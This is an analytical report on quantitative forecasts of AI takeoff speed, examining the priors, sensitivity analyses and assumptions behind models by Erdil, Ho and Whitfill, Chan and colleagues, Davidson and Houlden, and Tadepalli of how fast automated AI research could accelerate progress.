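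Even if the formula is right, the effect of a delay on takeoff speed depends on why AGI came late. Another winner of the contest, writing as steven0461, described scenarios in which transformative AI has not arrived by 2050. According to Metaculus' summary, the three he thought most likely were that it needs much more computing power than expected (21%), that regulators and others coordinate to prevent or delay it (16%), and that a catastrophe comes first (14%). Much higher computing needs would probably also make AGI more expensive to improve, which lowers r. Governments that had delayed AGI would probably also limit the resources devoted to improving it, and a catastrophe could leave a smaller economy. Because the cause of the delay also tends to slow takeoff in each case, a simulation that draws P, q and r independently overstates how much a delay speeds up takeoff.

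## From priors to a distribution of takeoff times

Erdil draws B, r, P and q independently, calculates the takeoff time for each set of draws and sorts the results. In his essay for Metaculus, he reports a 25th percentile of about one month, a median of about three months and a 75th percentile of about one year. His priors are simple enough that a reader can reproduce these percentiles with a pocket calculator.

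### The quartiles by hand

The logarithm of the takeoff time is

ln t = −B ln x(0) − ln B − ln r

With every input at its median, B is 0.5, r is 3 and ln x(0) is 4.5 − 2.7 = 1.8. This gives

ln t = −0.90 + 0.69 − 1.10 = −1.31

so t is 0.27 years, or a little over three months.

For the spread, hold B at 0.5 for a moment. Then ln t is a sum of independent normal variables, one each for P, q and r, and their variances add:

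0.5² × 2.5² + 0.5² × (ln 3)² + (ln 3)² = 1.56 + 0.30 + 1.21 = 3.07

Letting B vary adds another 0.23. The total is 3.30, and its square root is a log standard deviation of 1.82.

The quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.674 standard deviations from the median. The quartiles of the takeoff time are therefore a factor of exp(0.674 × 1.82), or 3.4, below and above its median of 0.27 years, at 29 days and 11 months. The 90% range uses 1.645 in place of 0.674, which makes the factor 20 and the range five days to 5.4 years.

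This treats the result as exactly log-normal. Integrating numerically over B instead gives a median of 3.5 months, quartiles of 31 days and 11 months, and a 90% range from 4.8 days to 5.1 years (own calculations). Both versions agree with Erdil's rounded percentiles.

A quarter of the draws give a takeoff of a month or less, which is implausibly fast if each new AI system takes at least a month to build. Just under 1% give a takeoff of less than a day (own calculation).

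### Why the result is nearly log-normal

For any fixed B, the takeoff time is exactly log-normal. At B = 0.4, its median is 4.9 months and its log standard deviation is 1.55. At B = 0.6, the median is 2.3 months and the log standard deviation is 1.97. The full distribution is a mixture of these log-normals over B. Their medians differ by a factor of about two, while one standard deviation within each is a factor of five to seven, so the mixture looks much like a single log-normal.

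The mixture differs slightly from the log-normal approximation in the tails, because stronger feedback shortens the typical takeoff and widens the spread around it. The mixture puts 0.8% of its probability below one day, compared with 0.6% for the approximation, and 2.1% above ten years, compared with 2.4% (own calculations).

None of this is evidence that real takeoff times follow a log-normal distribution, since the shape comes from the priors.

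### A mean five times the median

The mean of a log-normal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2). With σ = 1.82 this factor is 5.2, so the mean takeoff time is about 1.4 years, which is longer than 82% of the draws. The mean is higher than the median because slow draws raise it more than fast draws lower it. Compared with a draw at the median, one that is twenty times slower adds more than five years to the total being averaged, while one that is twenty times faster subtracts only about three months.

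Strictly, the mean is infinite, because the normal prior on B has some density at zero. A simulation with 10,000 draws would not show this. Its average is usually near 1.3 years, because the lowest B drawn is typically about 0.12 (own calculations).

Replacing the normal prior on B with a log-normal one would remove the problem at zero but create another at large values of B. In a quarter of Erdil's draws, x(0) is below 1, so x(0)^(−B) grows very quickly as B rises. The upper tail of a log-normal prior falls too slowly to offset this growth, so the mean takeoff time would still be infinite, although the draws responsible are too rare to ever see in practice. Erdil reports only percentiles, which avoid both problems.

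### Where the spread comes from

Because ln t is approximately a sum, we can split its variance among the inputs, which is a simple case of Sobol sensitivity analysis. The table shows how much variance each input produces when it varies and the effects of the others are held at their averages (own calculations).

| Input | Variance of ln t | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy, P | 1.56 | 47% |
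| Rate parameter, r | 1.21 | 37% |
| Share devoted to AI, q | 0.30 | 9% |
| Feedback exponent, B | 0.15 | 5% |
| Interaction of B with P and q | 0.07 | 2% |

The interaction term exists because B multiplies ln x(0), so the effect of a larger economy depends on how strong the feedback is.

B has a small share because its prior is narrow and because, at x(0) = 6, raising B by 0.1 lowers ln t by only about 0.1 × (1.8 + 2) = 0.38, where 1.8 is ln x(0) and 2 is 1/B. If x(0) were about 0.14, ln x(0) would be −2, the two terms would cancel, and small changes in B would have almost no effect on the takeoff time.

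Erdil says least about P, which matters most. His other winning essay for Metaculus, *Phase transitions and AGI*, contains a rough calculation that may explain his prior. The industrial phase of economic history has lasted about ten doublings of world output, so he estimates a 10% chance that it ends in any given doubling. This puts the median end about seven doublings away, close to the median of 6.5 in his prior on P. The takeoff essay does not mention this calculation, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, nearly half of the variance in his takeoff times comes from a prior based on a handful of growth phases that did not involve AI.

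Knowing P exactly would still leave a lot of uncertainty. With P fixed at 90, the 75th percentile would be about six times the 25th, compared with eleven times under Erdil's priors (own calculation).

### Changing one prior at a time

The variance shares depend on the priors that Erdil chose. The next table replaces one prior at a time and keeps the other three (own calculations). The gamma prior has the same 90% range for r as Erdil's log-normal. The last row is based on the quartiles of Metaculus' *What will be the real world GDP* (2020) as they stood in December 2024, and rounds the 2022 world economy to $100 trillion.

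| Prior changed | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Over ten years, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 days | 3.5 months | 11 months | 2% |
| B log-normal, median 0.5, log standard deviation 0.2 | 30 days | 3.3 months | 11 months | 2% |
| B normal, 0.5 ± 0.25 | 31 days | 4.4 months | 17 months | 6% |
| r log-normal, factor of error 6 | 22 days | 3.4 months | 16 months | 6% |
| r gamma | 23 days | 2.4 months | 8 months | 2% |
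| q cut off at 20% | 37 days | 4.0 months | 13 months | 2% |
| P log-normal, median 1.7, factor of error 2.5 | 10 months | 2 years | 5 years | 11% |

For B, a log-normal prior gives practically the same takeoff times as a normal prior of the same width. The width matters more than the shape. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the fast quartile of takeoff times doesn't change, but the chance of a wait of more than ten years triples, and over a third of that chance comes from draws in which output never blows up. For r, the shape of the prior does matter. Replacing Erdil's prior with a gamma distribution that has the same 90% range shortens the median takeoff time by about 30%, because the gamma's median rate is higher.

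Only the change to P substantially alters the takeoff forecast, lengthening it from months to years. It also makes the feedback exponent almost irrelevant, because the median x(0) becomes 0.11, close to the value at which the two effects of B cancel.

### The forecasters' version of P

Erdil ran the same test himself in 2022. When he changed the distribution of P to match the Metaculus community's expectations, his percentiles became four months, one year and three years. He doesn't say which forecast he used or what its median was, but the formula allows a guess. With B = 0.5 and r = 3, a takeoff of one year requires

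x(0) = (1 / (0.5 × 3))² = 0.44

Dividing by the median share of 6.7% gives a P of about 6.6, or 2.7 doublings (own calculation). This is consistent with his remark that AGI might come after two to three doublings, which he says is in line with a community forecast.

It is harder to reconcile with the surviving forecasts from that time. Metaculus' *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, another entry in the contest, lists the community's February 2022 medians for AGI as 2042 under an easy definition and 2055 under a strict one. At 3% annual growth, the economy would be 1.8 or 2.7 times its 2022 size by those dates (own calculation). The 2024 median for the size of the economy is 1.7. These forecasts have long upper tails, which would pull Erdil's simulated times down, and the forecast may also have been higher in 2022. Either way, takeoff in his model is about twice as slow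 with the Metaculus medians now available as it was in his own version.

Consistent with this, Erdil said in a 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, that he expects AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does by around 2045. At 3% growth until then, P would be about 2, and his formula would give a takeoff of 22 months with the other inputs at their medians (own calculation). If AI speeds up growth before 2045, P will be larger and the takeoff shorter. He is also described in the interview as doubting that an intelligence explosion is plausible while still expecting explosive economic growth, so he might no longer accept the formula.

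### Direct forecasts of the same interval

Forecasters have also estimated the length of takeoff directly, without a growth model. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, a third winning essay in the contest, reports community medians from early 2022 of 13.5 and 7.15 months from AGI to superintelligence, for two differently worded questions. The essay points out that these medians contradict the community's expectation that AGI would meet the strict definition 15 years after the easy one, since a superintelligence would have to meet both.

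By July 2025, forecasters had come to expect a much slower takeoff. On Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the median of 320 forecasters was 30 months, with quartiles of 8 and 120. The upper quartile is about four times the median and the lower one a little more than a quarter, so the middle of this distribution is close to log-normal too. The upper tail is heavier than a log-normal's. Forecasters gave a 12% chance to more than 50 years, while a log-normal with the same quartiles would give about 7% and Erdil's priors less than 0.2% (own calculations).

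Weak AGI is a lower bar than Erdil's starting point, and superintelligence is not the same as infinite output, so the definitions alone could explain a difference in medians. It is harder for them to explain the difference in the tails. Some of the forecasters presumably allow for the possibility that progress stalls, that laws stop it, or that a model is wrong, whereas Erdil's priors cover only the inputs to one equation, which almost always reaches infinite output in finite time.

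### What independence leaves out

Erdil draws r and B separately, but his own calibration ties them together. With his revenue and investment figures and B left open, it gives

ln r = −2.3 + 6.9 B

where 6.9 is the logarithm of 1,000, the factor by which the world economy exceeded AI investment. The same revenue data therefore imply an r of 1.6 if B is 0.4 and an r of 6.3 if B is 0.6. In the simulation, a draw with weak feedback gets a rate centred on 3 all the same.

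If the centre of the prior on ln r moves by 6.9 for each unit of B, and Erdil's factor of 3 stays as the error around it, raising B by 0.1 lowers ln t by about 1.07 instead of 0.38. The variance of ln t then rises from 3.30 to 4.31, and B's share of it from 5% to 27%. The median hardly changes, at 3.6 months, but the quartiles spread to 26 days and 14 months, and the 90% range runs from three days to seven years. If the factor of 3 was meant to cover the error from B as well, the remaining error has to shrink, but the log standard deviation is still 1.96, compared with Erdil's 1.82 (own calculations).

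The link is stronger the further the calibration has to extrapolate. If investment is measured by capital spending, which was nearly 0.6% of world output in 2026, ln r rises by only 5.1 per unit of B, and B's share is 21% (own calculation). The link fades as AI investment approaches the size of the economy, because the data then come from a system closer to the one being modelled.

Other dependencies would narrow the distribution. If AGI arrives late because AI is hard to improve, a large P goes with a low r, and the two partly offset each other. For example, a correlation of −0.5 between ln P and ln r reduces the log standard deviation from 1.82 to 1.39. The median stays at 3.5 months, while the quartiles move in to 41 days and 8.5 months. The same correlation weakens Erdil's claim that a later AGI means a faster takeoff. When world output at deployment is twice as large, the expected takeoff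 is 18% shorter instead of 29% (own calculations).

Assuming independence could therefore either overstate or understate the uncertainty. The link between r and B follows from Erdil's equation, so it has better support than the correlation between P and r, which is a guess about why AGI might be late.

### When AI takes over research gradually

All these takeoff times assume that AI goes overnight from doing none of the research to doing all of it. Erdil's gradual version replaces the jump with a number ρ, which rises from 0 to 1 as AI learns to do more:

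dx/dt = r (f + x)^(ρ(1+B)) f^((1−ρ)(1+B))

Here x is again AI output alone, and f is the resources that people put in. To see what ρ does, hold it and f constant and start with x = 0. The equation then has an exact solution, and output blows up after

t = f^(−B) / (r (ρ(1+B) − 1))

When ρ is 1, the bracket equals B and the formula is the familiar one. For B = 0.5, r = 3 and f = 1, the takeoff time is 8 months at ρ = 1, 11 months at ρ = 0.9, 20 months at ρ = 0.8 and 6.7 years at ρ = 0.7. If ρ is two-thirds or below, output never blows up (own calculations). Takeoff could therefore take many times longer if AI can do most of the research but not all of it. A prior on ρ with some density at the threshold would produce the same kind of long tail as a prior on B that reaches zero.

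In reality ρ would keep rising, and people would change f in response. Erdil tried various schedules for ρ, based on different views of when AGI will arrive, along with rules for how f responds. He found that the speed of takeoff depends on both. In most plausible settings, signs that AGI is coming appear in the economy a year or two before it arrives.

He tested the simulations against a definition of slow takeoff by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. As AI Impacts, a research group, quotes it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano expected the same of an eight-year doubling and a two-year one. Some of Erdil's runs met the four-year test and others failed it. Runs met the eight-year test more often, which he had not anticipated. He ended with three forecasts:

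- 95% that AGI has a big impact on economic growth years before the singularity
- 75% that world output doubles in eight years before it doubles in two
- 50% that world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one

Other forecasters see less difference between the four-year and eight-year tests than Erdil does. On Metaculus, the community median was 57% for the four-year test in April 2025 (*Will there be a complete 4 year interval*, 2018) and 61% for the eight-year test that September (*Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling*, 2022). Forecasters there also expect the economy to react later than Erdil does. In July 2026, the median forecast on *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* was that the first year of 25% growth would come a little more than three years after AGI. With Erdil's original priors and a sudden switch, 92% of takeoffs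 would already be over by then (own calculation).

Erdil's three probabilities are judgements informed by trial runs, not percentiles of a simulation, because he put no prior on the path of ρ. He considered it infeasible to estimate the path from "the meager amount of data" he had collected. A prior on ρ is also harder to set than one on r or B, since ρ is a whole curve. Even a crude prior on the path needs one prior for the date when ρ passes the threshold and another for the time ρ then takes to reach 1. The threshold, 1/(1+B), varies from 0.60 to 0.75 over the 90% range of Erdil's B (own calculation), so the date would have to be correlated with B.

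Cost figures are a misleading source of data. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, doubted that people were the main bottleneck in chip-making, because labour accounts for only 20% to 30% of the cost of a modern chip factory. Erdil replied with the Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies powers of labour and capital. In this formula, labour's share of costs always equals labour's exponent, even when a shortage of workers is limiting production.

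A low labour share is compatible with a ρ close to zero in his gradual equation, because the other 70% to 80% of the cost pays for machines and buildings, which AI neither designs nor makes on its own. The equation also multiplies two powers, but that does not justify setting its human part, 1 − ρ, equal to the labour share. Doing so would put ρ at 0.7 to 0.8, already past the threshold for runaway growth when B is 0.5.

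Tom Davidson's later model avoids the problem by measuring the path in computing power. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives a best guess that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. Effective computing power is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Because the model interpolates between these two points, the path depends mainly on the size of the gap between them. The gap is a positive number known only to within a large factor, so a modeller can give it a log-normal prior.

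## Priors on the returns to automated AI research

Erdil's equation tracks all the resources that go into improving AI, but models built on λ/β track only the quality of AI software, A, and usually hold computing hardware fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a developer can use a better system for research almost immediately, whereas new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

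Such a model needs the returns to research, λ/β, and the pace of software progress at the moment AI takes over the research. It doesn't need P or q. Much of the disagreement is about what share of the prior on λ/β should lie above 1, where progress accelerates.

### Estimates from published papers

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated λ/β for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and output by using existing estimates of how fast the field's algorithms had become more efficient.

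Those estimates give one average growth rate per field, not a yearly series, so many combinations of λ and β fit them equally well. Ho and Whitfill therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior on the parameters and gives more weight to values that fit the data. They chose fairly vague priors under which exponential growth is the typical outcome. With so little data, the priors presumably account for some of the spread in their results.

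The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models starts just above the threshold, at 1.07, and extends to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill name several problems with their data. Ideas cross between fields, so a count of language-model papers misses some of the effort behind language models. For example, modern language models connect their layers in a way that owes a lot to computer vision. Counting only effort at AI companies similarly misses the academic research those companies draw on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would raise the estimated returns. Their output measure also assumes that software improved at a constant rate, although models that reason step by step may have sped up that improvement.

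Chan and colleagues add a reason to think the estimates are too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some software improvements help only at large scale, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the true returns higher.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that treats computing power as an input to research. They used OpenAI's figures from late 2022 onwards. In log points a year, where 0.69 means doubling every year, staff grew by 0.85 and spending on computing by 1.3, while software efficiency in language models grew by about 1.1. Computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so

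λ/β ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

This figure (own calculation) is just below the threshold even if hardware keeps growing. If computing power stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, and the two combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, only labour's share of the returns counts, which is one third. The central estimate for language models then falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. Whether research needs ever more computing power for experiments therefore matters more than most of the uncertainty within the published intervals.

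The data are better for computer chess, where programs' ratings form a proper series over time. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), whose method Ho and Whitfill follow, estimates returns of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish. For other kinds of software, its 90% intervals are as wide as 0.25 to 3.10 (linear programming) and 1.28 to 6.90 (programs that solve logical constraints). A modeller who trusted the best data would centre the prior below 1, but chess programs provide limited evidence about AI research.

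They also warn against estimating λ/β by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs. They think this method overstates the returns in chess, probably by a lot. According to the growth equation, the division gives λ/β only if output has grown at a steady rate. The result is too high if progress was slowing over the period and too low if it was speeding up.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

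Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how quickly progress would accelerate once AI does all the research. Averaged over the three fields, the central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the feedback exponent λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate rises tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings.

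They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from a recent estimate of how fast software alone reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Rounding up to nine doublings, they get

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The calculation assumes that λ and β stay constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

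By then software would be about 370 times better than at the start, and the equation would reach infinity less than two months later (own calculations). Software would be doubling every two weeks, but a large training run can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues list training runs among the possible bottlenecks and say there is no direct evidence of how much they would slow progress. Developers might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

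Another weak point is the λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. This is odd when researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. With the same ratio and a λ of 1, progress takes 23 months to reach a tenfold pace instead of 17 (own calculation).

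The calculation may also predict progress that is too slow, because it assumes research starts at today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while companies now employ thousands. That increase could speed up research from the first day, unless experiments ran short of computing power.

The next table combines this timing with uncertainty about the returns. It uses a log-normal prior fitted to each field's interval, as Li and colleagues did for computer vision, and keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. The last two columns are this report's calculations.

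| Field | 90% interval for λ/β | Chance that λ/β is above 1 | Chance of a tenfold pace within 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 | 74% | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 | 51% | 31% |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 | 97% | 82% |

The chance of acceleration ranges from about 50% to near certainty, depending on the field chosen. Reinforcement learning is much less likely than computer vision to pass the threshold for acceleration, but almost as likely to give a fast acceleration, because its wider prior puts more probability on high values. The interval for reinforcement learning is also lopsided, with a fitted median of 1.01, below the published central value of about 1.2. Moving the median up to 1.2 raises the field's chance of acceleration from 51% to 62%.

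### How far software can improve

When λ/β is only a little above 1, software must improve enormously before progress becomes ten times faster. The required improvement is about 13-fold at a λ/β of 1.9, about 90,000-fold at 1.2, and about 10²⁰-fold at 1.05 (own calculations, with β at 1.01). Software must reach a limit somewhere, so a model of the speed-up needs a prior on how far away that limit is.

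In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include such a limit in their Monte Carlo simulation. They use a central value of 1.2 for the returns to research and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. Each end is a factor of three from the centre, so the range is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The probability that the returns exceed 1 is 58% under a log-uniform prior over this range, and 61% under a log-normal prior with the same 90% range (own calculations). Their range is much wider than Ho and Whitfill's for computer vision.

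The limit is harder to estimate than the returns because there is no past growth rate to measure. In an online reply about the paper, one of its authors describes asking people how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then having others review the results. One reviewer suggested that further fundamental improvements might be possible, and the author included them to avoid a conservative bias. The author calls the estimates especially speculative and accepts that the simulation should have used a much wider range, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

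With Chan and colleagues' exponent of 0.39, progress speeds up by at most a factor of six if software can improve a hundredfold before the returns collapse, 15 if it can improve a thousandfold, and about 220 if it can improve a millionfold (own calculations). A narrow prior on the limit to software improvement therefore removes both the largest and the smallest explosions, even if the prior on the returns is wide.

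### Two conditions for an explosion

In these models, A is a single number, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, rejects this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. By the usual equation, he argues, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

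He divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. As the technology level A rises, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ), and efficiency grows as A^η. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how well one task can substitute for another. An ε of zero means no substitution, and the model assumes ε is below 1.

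With fixed numbers of researchers and chips, growth in this model accelerates without end, and A becomes infinite in finite time, only if both of these hold:

- efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- capability returns: λμ / ((1 − ε)β) > 1

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI completes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people increasingly limit the pace of the whole project. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do a growing range of work, but the same computing power has to be spread across all of it. The AI workforce then grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

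Tadepalli estimates both returns from growth rates in log points a year. Efficiency grows by 0.92 and research staff by 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Lowering them by about 6% would bring them to the threshold.

Capability takes more steps, because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half of the time. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that the share of research hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k) once T is large. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains. Only part of the growth in the horizon comes from software, and the result is

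capability returns = k × software share × horizon growth / ((1 − ε) × staff growth) = 3.45

### Six priors and one simulation

The table lists the prior for each input.

| Input | Central value | Range | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Log-normal |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Log-normal |
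| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform |
| Tail index k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform |
| Elasticity of substitution ε | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform |

The shapes of the priors largely follow the evidence behind the inputs. Both log-normal priors are for positive rates whose sources publish a central estimate and a confidence interval. METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, and this interval sets the width of the time-horizon prior.

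Tadepalli uses log-uniform priors for positive quantities that have plausible bounds but no clear error distribution. The upper bound for research staff comes from Ho and Whitfill's calculation that adds computing for experiments, and he mirrors it on the logarithmic scale to get the lower bound. For k, he bases the central value on the 15 tasks in METR's set with measured times above four hours and gets the bounds by fitting different data. Including tasks as short as one hour gives 0.52, and a study of experienced software developers gives 1.87.

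Software's share of progress and the elasticity both lie between 0 and 1, and Tadepalli draws them from uniform priors. A log-uniform prior could not include the elasticity's lower bound of zero. Nobody has estimated the elasticity for this kind of research, so he takes its central value from GATE.

Tadepalli draws all six inputs independently 200,000 times. The capability and efficiency conditions both hold in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He stresses that 49% is a share of draws from priors chosen to span the evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

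A hand calculation gives the same efficiency result as the simulation. The logarithm of the returns is the difference between two independent quantities, so their variances add. Efficiency growth contributes 0.40² = 0.16 and staff growth contributes ln(1.15/0.64)²/12 = 0.03, which gives a log standard deviation of 0.43. The median, 1.07, is 0.16 standard deviations above the threshold of 1, so 56% of draws are above the threshold (own calculation). Because the median is so close to 1, small changes in the inputs have a large effect on this share.

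For capability, the choice of bounds lowers the median draw to 2.01, compared with a central estimate of 3.45, because it puts the midpoints of the priors on k and the elasticity at about 1.0 and 0.4, below the central values of 1.31 and 0.61. The condition still holds in 85% of the draws.

Staff growth is probably more uncertain than its prior implies. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading laboratories, but his efficiency figures come from models built by many organisations. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Using that figure would raise the efficiency returns to 4.4 (own calculation). Erdil faced the same mismatch when he calibrated r, and preferred totals for the whole field. Tadepalli also points out that the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, while the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

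Dividing growth rates is also subject to the warning in *Estimating Idea Production*. If efficiency progress was slowing over the period, the true returns are below 1.07. The simulation doesn't account for this error or for any limit on computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Which input matters most

Tadepalli uses Sobol sensitivity analysis to find out how much each input contributes to the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. He scores each draw 1 if it gives an explosion and 0 if it doesn't. With explosions in 49% of draws, the variance of the score is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. For efficiency growth, the analysis then works like this:

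1. Fix efficiency growth at one value, let the other five inputs vary, and find the share of draws that explode. If this share is p, the remaining variance is p(1 − p).
2. Repeat for many values of efficiency growth drawn from its prior, and average the remaining variances.
3. Divide that average by the original 0.25 and subtract the result from 1. This is the Sobol index, the share of the variance that one would expect to remove by learning efficiency growth exactly.

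Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none explode, so almost no uncertainty remains. Among the fastest fifth, 85% explode and about half of the variance remains. Averaged over the whole prior, knowing the rate of efficiency growth removes 45% of the variance.

The calculation compares pairs of draws that share the value of one input and differ in the rest. The more often the two outcomes agree, the more that input matters. When two draws have the same efficiency growth and one leads to an explosion, the other does too 72% of the time, compared with 49% for unrelated draws (own calculation from the index).

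The index for staff growth is 11%, and the indices for the other four inputs are each 2% or less. Learning all five would remove 24%, still much less than learning efficiency growth alone. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and other inputs. For example, staff growth can decide the outcome when efficiency growth is near the threshold, but hardly matters when efficiency growth is very slow.

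Like the variance shares for Erdil's model, these percentages depend on the priors. Efficiency growth has a high index because its prior is wide and centred close to the threshold. The time horizon has an index of almost zero because its prior is narrow and the capability condition usually holds. A wider prior on staff growth, extending down to the sector-wide figure, would increase that input's share. Computing power for experiments has no index because the model doesn't include it.

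### Averaging estimates that differ tenfold

The prior on efficiency growth combines four sources:

- Prices for running publicly available models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware, imply growth of 1.17 a year.
- The computing power needed to train language models to a fixed performance fell at a rate of 0.99 a year.
- In image recognition, the corresponding rate was 0.92.
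- An analysis of language models that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale gives 0.09.

Tadepalli gives the first source half of the weight, because the efficiency of running models is what determines the size of an AI workforce. The other three get a sixth each. The weighted average is

0.5 × 1.17 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09)/6 = 0.92

which becomes the median of a log-normal prior. For the width, he averages the sources' own log standard deviations with the same weights and gets 0.40. The analysis with the lowest rate has no published interval, so he borrows one from the estimate for training language models.

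The width of the pooled prior does not depend on how much its four sources disagree. The prior would be the same if all four had reported exactly 0.92 with the same relative errors. It gives efficiency growth below 0.3 a probability of about 1 in 400, although one source's estimate is below 0.1.

The next table compares other ways of combining the same sources. All rows but the first are own calculations, as is the last column.

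| Method | Median growth of efficiency | Chance that efficiency returns are above 1 | Chance of growth below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the rates (Tadepalli) | 0.92 | 56% | 0.3% |
| The same, without the lowest source | 1.08 | 70% | 0.1% |
| Weighted geometric average, same width | 0.71 | 34% | 2% |
| Log-linear pool | 0.54 | 13% | 6% |
| Mixture of the four distributions | 0.96 | 57% | 17% |

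A log-linear pool raises each of the four distributions to the power of its weight and multiplies them, so precise sources count for more. Tadepalli rejects this method because the precision of the lowest source is borrowed. That is a good objection to the pool's 13%, but it doesn't apply to the geometric average, which keeps his weights and width and still gives only 34%. An explosion needs both conditions, so it could occur in at most 34% of draws. The difference comes from treating errors as multiplicative when choosing the centre, as the log-normal prior already does for the width.

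A mixture draws from each source in proportion to its weight, on the assumption that one of them is right. It leaves the chance of passing the threshold almost unchanged but gives a sixth of the probability to very slow progress. The resulting prior has two separate humps, with hardly any probability between 0.2 and 0.3.

The four rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The analysis behind the lowest figure accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit grows with the scale of computing, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else. If hardware stops growing, as the definition of a software explosion assumes, it isn't clear how many more gains that depend on scale researchers could find. A modeller could make this question a separate input in the simulation, with two possible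 answers. If the answers are averaged into one bell curve instead, the Sobol analysis can't show how much it would help to settle the question.

### Whether progress explodes and how fast

An explosion in Tadepalli's model can be very slow, because his definition requires only that growth keeps accelerating. His simulation gives no dates. A rough timing is possible for the late stage, when AI does nearly all the research and efficiency is the bottleneck. If efficiency grows at a rate g at the start of that stage, and n is the growth of research staff from the calibration, the pace rises tenfold after

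t = 0.9 / (λ(g − n))

With λ at 1, the highest value the model allows, the central estimates imply that reaching the tenfold pace would take 0.9/(0.92 − 0.86), or 15 years (own derivation). Efficiency would have to improve by a factor of about 10¹⁵ by then, which must be far beyond any plausible limit. If efficiency grew by 1.9 a year instead of 0.92, reaching that pace would take about ten months.

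For a tenfold pace within 18 months, g has to exceed n by at least 0.6, which happens in about 13% of draws from Tadepalli's priors, even without checking the capability condition (own calculation). So although 49% of draws from these priors give an explosion, one as fast as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues is fairly unlikely.

Different starting speeds explain part of the contrast. Chan and colleagues start from software that doubles every 4.5 months, or grows by 1.85 log points a year. Tadepalli's central value is a doubling every nine months, and 1.85 is at about the 96th percentile of his prior. With a nine-month doubling and the same exponent of 0.39, Chan and colleagues would have got almost three years instead of 17 months (own calculation). They measure progress by the computing power needed to train a model, while Tadepalli relies mainly on the cost of running one, so each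 starting speed could be right for its own measure.

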